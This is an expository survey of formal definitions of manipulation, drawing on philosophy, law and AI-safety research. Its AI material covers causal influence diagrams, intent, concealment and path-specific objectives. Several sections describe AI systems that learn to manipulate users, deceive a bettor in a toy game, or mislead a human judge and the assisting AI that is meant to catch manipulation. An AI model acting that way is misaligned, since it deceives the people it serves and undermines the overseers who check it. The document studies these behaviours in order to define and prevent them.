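# How formal definitions of manipulation classify contested cases

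## What the definitions are asked to sort

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with two other kinds of influence: rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and leaves the decision to them, and coercion, which uses force or the threat of force. Much of the influence in advertising, politics, medicine and family life is neither, and people call some of it manipulative and some of it harmless. A formal definition of manipulation is meant to separate the manipulative cases from the harmless ones, using conditions exact enough to check against a description of an influencer (the person or system that exerts the influence) and a target (the person whose beliefs, feelings or choices it affects). Several definitions compete, and they classify the same cases differently.

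The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) starts with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He has run out of good reasons to give her and is unwilling to use force. He could still make her feel guilty about her preference, nag her until she gives in, or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she goes her own way. Each tactic could reasonably count as manipulation, and each falls between persuasion and coercion, so one could therefore define manipulation as everything in between.

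That definition is too broad. Someone who dresses up for a job interview wants to give an impression that one day's clothes are poor evidence for. A gruesome picture of what smoking does to the body may put off a smoker who already knew every fact in it. A parent who asks a child to imagine being the target of a cruel joke appeals more to feeling than to fact. It would be odd to call the interview suit manipulative, and the picture and the parent's question are not obviously manipulative either. A usable definition has to count some cases in the middle ground as manipulation and exclude others.

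### Which influences are manipulative, and when manipulation is wrong

The encyclopedia entry separates two questions. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, her interrogator, plays on her guilt until she reveals where it is. One can say without contradiction that Irving manipulated her and was right to do so.

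The question here is identification, or what counts as manipulation. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for answering this first and then judging separately whether a given instance is justified. The alternative is to treat "manipulative" as a word that, like "cruel", already includes a moral judgment. Most philosophers avoid building that judgment completely into the definition, and the philosopher Allen Wood gives a good reason. If "manipulation" simply means wrongful influence, calling an act manipulation cannot be evidence that it was wrong, because one would already have to know it was wrong to use the word.

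The two questions still affect each other. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence short of coercion except rational persuasion, and who also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that only rational persuasion is ever permissible. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so one of the two claims must be rejected. The word "manipulation" also expresses disapproval in ordinary speech, so people who like the result of some influence may hesitate to call it manipulation for that reason alone. This can distort the judgments used to test a definition.

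### How a case tests a definition

To test a definition, one first specifies the facts of a case: what the influencer did, knew and wanted, what the target knew and felt, and what happened. One then checks each condition of the definition against those facts. If the definition joins its conditions with "and", a single unmet condition makes the verdict "not manipulation"; if it joins them with "or", a single met condition makes the verdict "manipulation". Finally, one compares the verdict with what a careful person would say about the case.

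On one view, manipulation is hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. When a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why, so the nagging does not count as manipulation under this definition. Yet nagging is one of the standard examples of manipulation, so the definition is underinclusive, meaning that it misses clear cases. On another view, manipulation is any deliberate influence by non-rational means. This definition is overinclusive because it counts harmless influence, such as wearing a suit to an interview, as manipulation. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counterexamples like these seriously undermined accounts that rest on hidden influence, on the subversion of autonomy or on the bypassing of rationality. The paper argues that the most influential surviving account, which treats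 manipulation as trickery, fails too.

Changing a definition to fix one case can make it misclassify others. A philosopher who wants to classify the interview suit as non-manipulative might require that manipulation bypass the target's deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. That requirement excludes the suit, but it also excludes all ten tactics in the encyclopedia's list for Irving, since Tonya deliberates under every one of them. A single case can therefore show that a definition is wrong without showing how to fix it. Pairs of cases are more informative. If two stories differ in only one fact, such as whether the influencer's claim was true, and a definition classifies them differently, then that fact determines the classification, and one can ask whether it should.

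A mismatch between a definition's verdict and our judgment does not always count against the definition. Sometimes the description of the case leaves out a relevant fact. Whether a guilt trip is manipulative may depend on whether the target was about to do something seriously immoral, in which case some guilt is the right response. Sometimes we should change the judgment instead. Most moral philosophers use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium, which adjusts principles and judgments to each other until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the judgments used are normally "considered" ones: the person judging knows the relevant facts, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain from the answer. Even these judgments are provisional. If a definition fits most of our firm judgments and there are independent reasons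 to believe it, it may be reasonable to give up the one judgment it contradicts, which philosophers call biting the bullet. But we could save any definition by giving up enough judgments, so it matters how many we would have to give up, how confident we were in them, and what we would gain by accepting the definition.

The survey chapter *Online manipulation* points out that the intuitions in this literature may be those of philosophers in rich Western countries. It adds that surveying other people would help only if manipulation is not a technical concept that takes expertise to apply.

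Datasets of manipulative conversation provide some evidence of how far people's intuitive judgments agree. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students labelled dialogues for mental manipulation. Their agreement was 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators scored 17 conversations from 1 to 5 for manipulation. They gave the same score to about a third of the conversations, but their agreement was 0.61 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) used transcripts of AI agents influencing each other, and annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about the means of influence in each. When two people read the same transcript, they matched on 68 percent of the answers, and their agreement was 0.27 after correction for chance.

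These low numbers do not show that people lack a shared concept of manipulation. Seventeen conversations is a very small sample, and a transcript rarely reveals what the speaker knew or wanted. The students in *SELF-PERCEPT* found shaming and anger fairly easy to label but had trouble with denial and feigned innocence. A plausible explanation is that a denial is manipulative only if it is insincere, which the words alone do not show. Philosophical cases avoid this problem by stipulating what the speaker knows and wants. Some of the disagreement may well be about the concept itself, but these figures do not distinguish it from disagreement caused by missing information.

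### Why AI systems need stated conditions

People mostly manage without a definition of manipulation, and some philosophers think none is possible. Shlomo Cohen, for example, holds that instances of manipulation resemble each other in overlapping ways, with no set of features common to all of them and no sharp boundary. That isn't a problem for someone who judges one case at a time, but training objectives and audits need a definition. A training objective has to turn each model output into a number, and an audit has to apply the same rule to every system it examines.

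Once a rule is written down, it can be tested like any other definition. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in language models, gives explicit rules for 15 strategies. A model counts as "doubling down" if, when the user challenges its view or points out an error, it plans not to compromise and refuses to acknowledge the limitations of its position. The rule describes a familiar kind of stubbornness, but read literally, it also seems to cover a model that is right about a drug dose and holds firm when a mistaken user challenges it.

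The choice of definition also determines what an audit measures. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason. Under that definition even a failed attempt is a harm, which the study calls process harm and estimates by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages. The study also measured how much participants changed their beliefs and behaviour after a conversation, compared with people who had only read information cards. It calls this measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy, because a participant may have changed their mind in response to a good argument. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict the amount of change, so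 an auditor who counts cues and an auditor who counts changed minds could rank the same two models in opposite orders. The EU's AI Act uses a third criterion, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

When Irving nags Tonya, we can ask what he intends. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how an AI system could come to manipulate people although nobody designed it to. A language model may imitate manipulative passages in the human writing it learns from. A system that learns from clicks, viewing time or approval may learn to exploit people's weaknesses. For example, a video platform might draw viewers into a long series that they finish only because they have already watched hours of it. A definition that requires intent must therefore specify what counts as intent in a program,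 and a definition without that requirement risks classifying accidents as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues judged the definitions available at the time either too vague to implement or hard to apply across domains.

Legislators have also had to decide whether manipulation requires intent. The AI Act bans techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as applying even where no one intended to manipulate. However, the same clause includes the phrase "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which leaves some room for argument about what purpose is required and whose it must be.

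### The six cases

Each of the following cases isolates one feature that might excuse an influence or change its classification.

- A charity shows donors a true and moving photograph of a child in need. Does truth acquit?
- A seller tells no lies and hides nothing, but keeps pressing until saying no becomes uncomfortable. Does openness acquit?
- A chatbot praises a user's mediocre poem, and praise is what the user came for. Does the target's wish acquit?
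- Developers train a model on the judgments of raters, people who score its answers, and the model learns to sound right to them whether or not it is right. Whose intent counts, if anyone's?
- A social media feed picks each post to keep its users engaged, and over months their tastes and opinions shift. Does it matter whether one looks at a single post or at the whole period?
- A canteen puts the fruit at eye level and the cake out of easy reach, and people eat better as a result. Does benefit acquit?

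### How to read a causal influence diagram

Several of the definitions for AI systems use causal influence diagrams. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version that most of this work uses. A diagram contains three kinds of node: decisions, which the system makes; facts about the world; and utilities, the quantities the system tries to maximize. An arrow means that one thing affects another. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the system knows that fact when it decides.

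Their example is a program that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. A small version has three nodes:

posts → opinion → clicks

"Posts" is the decision, "opinion" is the user's state of mind after reading, and "clicks" is the reward. A second arrow runs directly from "posts" to "clicks" and represents people clicking on what already interests them. The route through "opinion" represents posts changing the user, who then clicks more.

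That route matters in deciding whether a system has a control incentive over a variable, which means that it can raise its reward by changing that variable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user clicks on 30 of every 100 posts, political or not, as long as their opinions stay as they were, and on 50 of every 100 once political posts have changed those opinions. The program gets the most clicks by showing political posts. If it showed them but the user kept the opinions they would have had after reading apolitical ones, clicks would fall back to 30. All of the gain therefore comes through opinion, so the program has a control incentive over opinion.

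Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with one decision, a control incentive over a variable is possible if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. The result suggests that designers could remove the incentive to control the user's opinion by rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The arrow from "opinion" to the reward then disappears, but the program still has a reason to choose posts the user would like. This works only if the predictions reflect the user's original preferences, without the changes that earlier posts have made to them.

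The diagram leaves out how strong an incentive is and, as Carroll and colleagues stress, whether a system with limited data or training will ever act on it. Someone also has to choose the nodes, and it is not obvious that a person's beliefs and preferences can be separated into different ones. The diagram also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The arrows are the same for the tutoring program, with mathematics exercises in place of posts, understanding in place of opinion, and test scores in place of clicks. The program has a control incentive over what its students understand, and that is why anyone would want to use it.

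## Definitions that look at the influencer's incentives, intent and concealment

The tutoring program and the post recommender have the same diagram, so a definition needs another condition to classify only the recommender as manipulative. Computer scientists have mostly looked for that condition in the influencer's incentives, its intent, and whether it conceals what it is doing.

### Control incentives

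The best reason to start with incentives is that doing so doesn't require looking inside the system. Designers who know what a program can do and what earns it a reward can draw the diagram before training starts and look for a path from the program's decision through the target's state of mind to the reward. The check works even for systems whose designers never considered manipulation. Looking at incentives also fits manipulation by people, since Carroll and colleagues found that some older definitions require the manipulator to benefit.

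The criterion is also useful for judging safeguards, as *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) shows. Suppose a system is trained on human feedback, and the human judge is given a second AI that points out errors and warns of attempts at manipulation. The warnings may make manipulation harder, but they don't remove the path from the system's output, through the judge, to the reward. The system now also has an incentive to mislead the second AI.

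However, an incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee manipulation. A partly trained system may never act on the incentive, and a system with a narrow range of outputs may be unable to change anyone much.

Manipulation also doesn't require an incentive. Carroll and colleagues imagine an untrained system with random settings. It has no objective and therefore no incentives, but by chance it reliably and covertly shifts what people believe about some topic, and it reasons about their minds as it does so. Such a system is extremely unlikely, but a more ordinary example is a language model that has learned to imitate manipulative sales letters. Its training rewarded it for predicting text, and influencing readers could not increase that reward.

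### Intent

A recommender may have an incentive to change its users' opinions, and those opinions may change for some other reason. Requiring intent is meant to exclude such cases. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They concede that there is no consensus on what that involves. Two older definitions of intent are more exact.

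Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, distinguish intending an action from intending an outcome. An agent who does *a* intended to do it if at least one other action was available and none had a higher expected utility (EU):

EU(a) ≥ EU(a′) for every available action a′

A climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. He had no choice at that moment, so the requirement of an alternative means that he did not intend to let go.

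For manipulation, outcomes matter more. Roughly, agents intend to affect something if they would have acted differently had it been settled in advance. For example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is going to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 units to Louis, and going to jail is worth -200. Louis would leave the bomb at home rather than risk jail if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

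The rough version fails if Louis wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. Settle Rufus's fate and Louis still plants the bomb for Sibella; settle hers and he still plants it for Rufus. He would seem to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of variables. An agent who does *a* intends to affect a variable if it belongs to a set S for which

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with S fixed as it would be under a) for some alternative a′

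and no smaller set within S passes the same test. With both deaths settled Louis has no motive left, so he intends to affect whether each of them dies.

The post recommender, which gets 50 clicks for political posts and 30 for apolitical ones, meets this definition. If the user's opinions were going to change anyway, and the changed user clicked on half of whatever appeared, apolitical posts would get 50 clicks too. Showing political posts would no longer get the program more clicks, so by this definition it intends to affect the user's opinions.

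Whether an effect counts as intended depends on which alternatives one considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. The same problem arises with a seller's pitch, which could be compared with silence or with a plainer pitch.

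*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definition of intent on criminal law. In Carroll and colleagues' summary, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action causes the result, and benefits from it. Ashton's own last condition is looser. It requires either that the agent aims at the result or that it could have chosen an action it expected to be less likely to cause it. The second option reflects how courts infer intent, since they cannot observe it directly. If someone fires a gun they know is loaded at another person's head, the fact that they could have refrained is good evidence of what they wanted. Taken literally, though, this option also counts foreseen side effects as aims. A person with toothache could avoid the pain of the dentist's drill by staying at home, but they don't go for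 the pain, which Ashton also treats as a side effect.

Accidents are easier to classify, because in Ashton's account agents do not intend results they could not foresee. They also do not intend the results of the random trial and error that begins many systems' training, since its purpose is to find out what different actions do. Intent does not depend on success, however. A would-be bomber who has bought fake explosives from the police still intends an explosion. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues count it as attempted manipulation if an AI system plans to influence people covertly but they turn out to be immune.

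A requirement of intent is most likely to miss side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a causal definition of intent that meets several of Ashton's requirements that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition does not. The newer definition covers only results that the agent desires. Suppose a chatbot that sells flood insurance can foresee that its descriptions of ruined houses will keep some customers awake at night. If the fright doesn't affect whether they buy, the chatbot does not intend it under this definition, however predictable it was.

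Ashton warns in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) that under a narrow notion of intent, unacceptable outcomes can count as unintended side effects. Criminal law has a wider notion, oblique intent, which includes side effects that were extremely likely. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, also requires less than full intent. She thinks manipulators must be pursuing some aim but can be merely reckless about how they achieve it.

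Applying any of these definitions to a trained system requires some knowledge of what the system predicts and prefers, which nobody can observe directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest testing its behaviour instead, by changing how its actions affect the world and seeing whether it adapts. If the system finds a new way to influence its users after experimenters block the old one, the influence is unlikely to be due to chance.

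### Concealment

Teachers intend to change their pupils' beliefs, and they benefit when the pupils do well, so a definition that combines only incentive and intent still classifies ordinary teaching as manipulation. One remedy is to require that the influence also be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who describe manipulation as "hidden influence", require that the influencer act intentionally and covertly and exploit weaknesses in how the target makes decisions.

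A good argument for the concealment condition is that people who don't know about an influence cannot consent to it, and may fail to resist it when they would have wanted to. The condition also explains an observation by the political theorist Robert Goodin, quoted in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020), that when we tell people someone is manipulating them, we take ourselves to be telling them something new.

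Carroll and colleagues use concealment to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. If people know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it, it is persuasion. If they explicitly do not assent and it succeeds anyway, it is coercion. Manipulation covers the remaining cases, in which people do not know about the influence.

The rule does not handle the open tactics on Irving's list well. Tonya can see that he is trying to make her feel guilty, and she may tell him to stop. If she then gives in, Irving has coerced her under the rule, although he neither used nor threatened force. The rule also does not cover someone who notices an influence and neither agrees nor objects, which must describe most people looking at most advertisements.

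Carroll and colleagues count influence as covert when the target is unaware of the *specific ways* in which a system is trying to change them. Shoppers know that a shop is trying to sell them things, but they may not know that it plays slow music to keep them there longer. If this standard is read strictly, nearly all influence by software is covert, because few users could say how a program chose what to show them. Asking people whether they noticed the influence is an unreliable test, because they can be wrong about how a system works and being asked makes them more likely to say yes.

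Some of the disagreement about concealment may be about whether influence bypasses rational deliberation, which is a separate condition. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* gives appeals to a user's biases and emotions as examples of covert influence. In the comments, Chris Lakin objected that anything could appeal to the biases of the wrong person, which leaves no objective way to say what is covert. Everitt answered that by "covert influence" he roughly meant influence that bypasses rational deliberation. But a smoker may know exactly what a gruesome picture is supposed to do to him, so its influence isn't concealed even if it bypasses his deliberation. Influence can also be concealed while deliberation is intact, as when a student reasons well about exercises without knowing why they come in that order.

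### From one definition to four axes

In the early version of their paper, Carroll and colleagues combined the three conditions and proposed that a system manipulates when it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" extend the definition to an untrained system that behaves manipulatively without having an objective.

The condition that a system acts as if it were pursuing an objective is also too broad, because any behaviour can meet it. For any behaviour *x*, one can invent an objective that gives a reward of 1 for *x* and 0 for everything else, and a system that does *x* then acts as if it were pursuing that objective. Carroll and colleagues suggest counting only objectives that describe the behaviour more briefly than a list of the behaviour would. They apply this to a recommender that is only a fixed table of responses. If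 the table influences everyone covertly across many different settings, "it keeps people engaged" is a short description of what it does, and the table is manipulative. If it influences one person in one setting and otherwise responds at random, the objective would have to specify that setting and would be about as complicated as the table, so they classify it as "No (likely)" for manipulation.

The tutoring program is harder to classify under this definition. It has an incentive to change what its students understand, it acts on that incentive, and most students don't know how it picks the next exercise. If their ignorance makes the influence covert, the program manipulates them. But Carroll and colleagues say that people could consent to having a system influence them to learn more mathematics, and with consent the influence would count as persuasion under the sorting rule. The classification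 then depends on how much a student has to know before her consent counts.

Carroll and colleagues' definition of manipulation does not require harm. On one counterfactual account, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it, which requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise. For a recommender, the alternative might be random posts, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. People's opinions also change without any manipulation, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues accept that their definition may therefore count some beneficial influence as manipulation. They think even influence with no measurable harm, such as some political advertising, can threaten autonomy.

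The published version keeps incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four axes along which notions of manipulation can differ, but it does not define manipulation. An auditor can still use the axes to describe the nagging teenager, who has a clear incentive and clear intent, conceals nothing and does little harm. But to decide whether this is manipulation, the auditor needs someone to choose which axes count and where on each of them manipulation begins.

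### A logic of concealed influence

Leturc and Bonnet define manipulation in a formal language. In their definition, a manipulator deliberately uses a victim's actions as a means to an end and makes sure to conceal this from the victim.

Let *i* be the influencer, *j* the target and φ any statement, such as "the product is sold". Kᵢφ means *i* knows φ, and Bᵢφ means *i* believes it. Eᵢφ means *i*'s actions lead to φ, whether or not *i* wanted that. Dᵢφ, which is new, means *i* deliberately brings φ about. Leturc and Bonnet write it as an E with a superscript d. The signs ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "if … then".

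They needed a new operator because an existing one made every consequence of a deliberate act deliberate. Suppose that someone crashes a car on purpose to collect the insurance, and a person dies in the crash. In the older logic, the driver deliberately killed that person. With the new operator this does not follow. Dᵢ obeys these rules:

- Dᵢφ → Eᵢφ. Whatever *i* deliberately brings about, *i*'s actions do lead to.
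- Nobody deliberately brings about a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens.
- (Dᵢφ ∧ Dᵢψ) → Dᵢ(φ ∧ ψ). Someone who deliberately brings about two things deliberately brings about both together. The converse fails: people who deliberately eat a hazelnut cake do not deliberately eat the hazelnuts and the dough as separate projects.
- Dᵢφ → KᵢDᵢφ, and ¬Dᵢφ → Kᵢ¬Dᵢφ. Agents always know what they are, and are not, deliberately bringing about.

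The basic formula for manipulation, and those for its neighbours, are as follows.

| Relation | Formula | What *i* deliberately brings about |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Dᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼDᵢEⱼφ ∧ ψ) | *j*'s actions lead to φ, and *j* does not know that *i* is deliberately causing this |
| Coercion | Dᵢ(Dⱼφ ∧ KⱼDᵢDⱼφ ∧ ψ) | *j* deliberately does φ and knows that *i* is deliberately causing this |
| Persuasion | Dᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ψ) | *j* believes φ |
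| Deception by hiding the source | Dᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼDᵢBⱼφ ∧ ψ) | *j* believes φ and does not know that *i* is deliberately causing the belief |
| Deception by a credible lie | Bᵢ¬φ ∧ Dᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼBᵢ¬φ ∧ ψ) | *j* believes φ, which *i* thinks false, and *j* does not know that *i* thinks so |

In each row, ψ is anything else that *i* is deliberately bringing about at the same time. The formula holds if some suitable ψ exists in a fixed, finite set of statements that the agents can reason about. The formulas need ψ because, as the hazelnut cake example shows, a plan can be deliberate as a whole without each part being deliberate on its own.

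The general definition covers eight forms of manipulation, which vary in three ways. The victim may act deliberately (Dⱼφ in place of Eⱼφ) or not. The manipulator may get the victim to do something or keep the victim from doing it (¬Eⱼφ). The manipulator may also keep the victim from knowing what is going on or from believing it (B in place of K).

Leturc and Bonnet apply the logic to an online seller who tells a customer, "You can trust me", and adds that the customer is free to check. In one scenario, the seller builds this trust to make a sale. In another, the customer trusts the seller and buys, but the seller is not deliberately influencing anyone. The customer cannot tell which scenario is real and so does not know about the influence. The first scenario is manipulation because the seller deliberately keeps the customer unaware.

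In another scenario, the customer doesn't trust the seller and knows that the seller intended the sale, but buys anyway. The logic classifies this as coercion, although the story contains no threat. Leturc and Bonnet's standard example of coercion is a robber who points a gun and makes sure that the victim notices. They describe this as pressure, but their formula only requires that the victim knows about the influence and that the robber made sure of it. A shopkeeper who tells you she wants to sell you a coat, and then sells it to you, would also satisfy the formula.

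The formulas for belief also cover more than the usual concepts of persuasion and deception. The formula for persuasion doesn't require giving reasons, and if the set of statements is rich enough, it also covers every credible lie. The formula for deception covers hiding the source even when φ is true, so someone who secretly spreads an accurate rumour counts as deceiving people, although deception in the usual sense requires a false belief.

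An influence can be covert because the target happens not to notice it or because the influencer hides it. Leturc and Bonnet require the second, so a tutoring program that makes no attempt to conceal its method does not manipulate students who never ask about it. Their logic also has a rule that agents always know what they are deliberately doing. This rule excludes Baron's reckless manipulator, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a recommender. The 2022 journal version, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems*, uses essentially the same definition. Both versions prove that the logic is sound and complete, meaning that its rules yield all and only the statements that hold in every model of the kind described. The proof does not establish whether the formulas capture what people mean by "manipulation".

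### When removing the incentive removes the advice

If manipulation requires intent, then a system that never intends to affect people's minds cannot manipulate them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to train such a system. Designers first mark part of the world, such as people's political beliefs, as "delicate" because good outcomes there are hard to define and deliberate damage is easy. The system then learns from a reward calculated as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour, so it earns no extra reward by changing that part.

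In a small demonstration, a program earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the program can push them into a river. An ordinary program pushes the person and collects 10 points. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the program calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and it takes the long route for 1 point. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the program takes the short route, because it can still respond to where the person is even though it has no incentive to move them.

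Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with penalising a system for changing people's preferences. A system with such a penalty tries *not to influence* its users, and may even keep them from developing new interests, whereas a system with a path-specific objective *doesn't try to influence* them. Farquhar and colleagues stress that it can still change them by accident. In their simulated recommender, users' preferences drifted somewhat even when the program chose topics at random.

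A betting game from Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, shows the drawback. A number is drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability. The sender sees it and reports a number to a bettor, who must guess the drawn number without seeing it. The sender earns something when the bettor guesses correctly, but one time in ten the sender would earn more if the bettor guessed the next number up (with 0 following 2). Only the sender knows when that is.

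An honest sender always reports the true number, while a dishonest one reports the next number up whenever that pays better. The bettor should follow the reports either way, because even the dishonest sender is right nine times in ten, while a blind guess is right one time in three.

If we now remove the path from the sender's report to the bettor's guess, the sender trains as if its reports had no effect. Because it could earn reward only through that guess, all reports are now equally good, so the sender learns nothing. The bettor loses the honest advice along with the dishonest reports and is back to guessing blindly.

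Neither incentive nor intent distinguishes the two senders. Both can earn a reward only by changing the bettor's guess. The honest sender also meets the causal test for intent, since it would have no reason to prefer one report over another if the bettor were going to guess correctly anyway. Sahbane and colleagues got better results with shielding, which checks each new strategy for deception and keeps the best one that passes. The shielded sender learned to report the true number every time. In another game, where the sender was also rewarded directly for its own action, both methods produced the best honest strategy. These are toy examples with a single round, a bettor whose strategy is fixed, and few enough situations to check them all. Shielding must also start from a strategy already known to be safe.

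Something similar would happen to the tutoring program. Suppose a student would score 60 on a test now and 80 after a good set of exercises. If the designers mark her understanding as delicate, the program calculates her score as if that understanding had stayed the same. The result is 60 whichever exercises it sets, so the program has no basis for choosing between them.

The designers could mark only the student's anxiety as delicate. The program could then raise her score by teaching her fractions, but it would have no incentive to raise it by frightening her into studying all night. Most parents would probably want that. But her knowledge of fractions and her fear are both states of mind on a path from the exercises to the reward, and the program could intend to affect either one, so the designers need their own reason for treating them differently.

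## Definitions that look at damaged reasoning and pressure

Some definitions of manipulation depend on whether an influence damaged the target's reasoning or made refusing worse for them. For example, parents may be happy for a program to teach their daughter fractions but not to frighten her into studying all night. The teaching leaves her with an understanding of fractions, while the frightening leaves her with a fear out of proportion to the importance of a school test.

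### A definition for language agents

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, propose a definition for AI systems that act only by producing text. They call a system's communication manipulative if three conditions hold:

1. The human registers something from the system.
2. The human responds in a way that benefits the system.
3. The human responds this way for at least one of these reasons: the communication bypassed the human's rational deliberation; the human adopted a faulty mental state; or the human was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it said.

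A faulty mental state is a belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention that falls short of the standard for its kind. The tutoring program's reward is the student's score, so it meets the first two conditions whenever she reads its exercises and then scores better. Even with the same incentive and intent, the program meets the third condition if she scores better because it made her unreasonably afraid, but not if she scores better because she understands fractions.

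Kenton and colleagues use "benefit" to mean something like a higher reward in training. They require it to distinguish manipulation from error. A system can mislead people for many reasons, including chance, and designers may never eliminate all of them. But designers choose what the system is rewarded for, so they can address misleading behaviour that earns reward. It is often unclear what counts as a benefit to a human manipulator, but the objective of an AI system can often be inspected.

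They do not require intent, because it is hard to say whether existing systems have any. They also cite Marcia Baron's argument that even human manipulators need not be aware of intending to manipulate.

Benefit is an imperfect substitute for intent. Suppose a chatbot that is rewarded for long conversations mistakenly gives a user the wrong train time, and the user misses the train and comes back to ask about the next one. All three conditions hold, since the user had a false belief, acted on it, and made the conversation longer, but the error was an accident. Conversely, the model that imitates manipulative sales letters gets no such benefit, so its letters do not count, however misleading they are. Kenton and colleagues allow for a different reading of "benefit", based on the objective that a system seems to pursue outside its training. That might cover the sales letters, but only if the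 model consistently behaves as if it wanted the sale.

They admit that their definition may be too broad. It covers a story that plays on the emotions, a joke that briefly makes the listener believe something false, and entertainment with an unexpected plot twist. The definition might exclude some of these if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment. For safety, they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it benefits the human. That is reasonable if the definition is used to select conversations for a person to review, but less reasonable if developers use it as a penalty in training, because the model would then learn not to tell jokes.

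Each of the three causes comes from a separate philosophical account of manipulation. Because the definition joins them with "or", any cause that is too broad makes the whole definition too broad.

### Bypassing reason

The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation perverts the way the person reaches decisions or forms preferences and goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows how difficult it is to define manipulation as bypassing reason, though that is a natural way to describe Raz's idea.

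On a strict reading, an influence bypasses reason if it produces behaviour without any input from deliberation, as people imagine hypnosis does. The philosopher Eric Cave also counts appeals to the target's unconscious motives, but even then none of Irving's tactics would bypass reason.

If "bypassing reason" is read loosely, it covers any non-rational influence on deliberation, even wearing a suit to an interview. One could reply that feelings are often part of good reasoning, so some emotional appeals are rational. But then one has to say which appeals are rational, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

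Anne Barnhill's workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* gives two examples that show why the type of psychological process isn't enough to identify manipulation. In the first, a nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by saying flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" Barnhill considers this manipulation. In the second, someone gets a date by asking in a cute, flirtatious way, which need not be manipulation. Both influences work through something other than the target's understanding.

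The strict reading is safer for Kenton and colleagues' definition. It adds only a few unusual cases, and the definition can still cover Irving's tactics through faulty mental states and pressure. The loose reading would include nearly every story, advertisement and compliment.

### Faulty mental states

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulation to adjusting someone's psychological levers. There are three main levers, namely belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings:

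- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those that are relevant to the situation.
- Desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do.
- Emotions should be appropriate to the facts, and should make things stand out only as much as they matter.

To act manipulatively is to try to move someone away from these ideals, which covers much more than lying. Suppose Jill is worried about losing her job. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he brings up the layoffs, hoping that her anxiety will make her give in. Even if everything he says is true, he is manipulating her, because he is making her dwell on something irrelevant to the decision.

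Noggle classifies influence by its direction rather than its method. A psychologist may use conditioning, which pairs behaviour with rewards, to give a patient desires that fit what the patient already believes is best. Noggle calls this therapy. The same conditioning would be manipulation if it were meant to produce desires that conflict with those beliefs.

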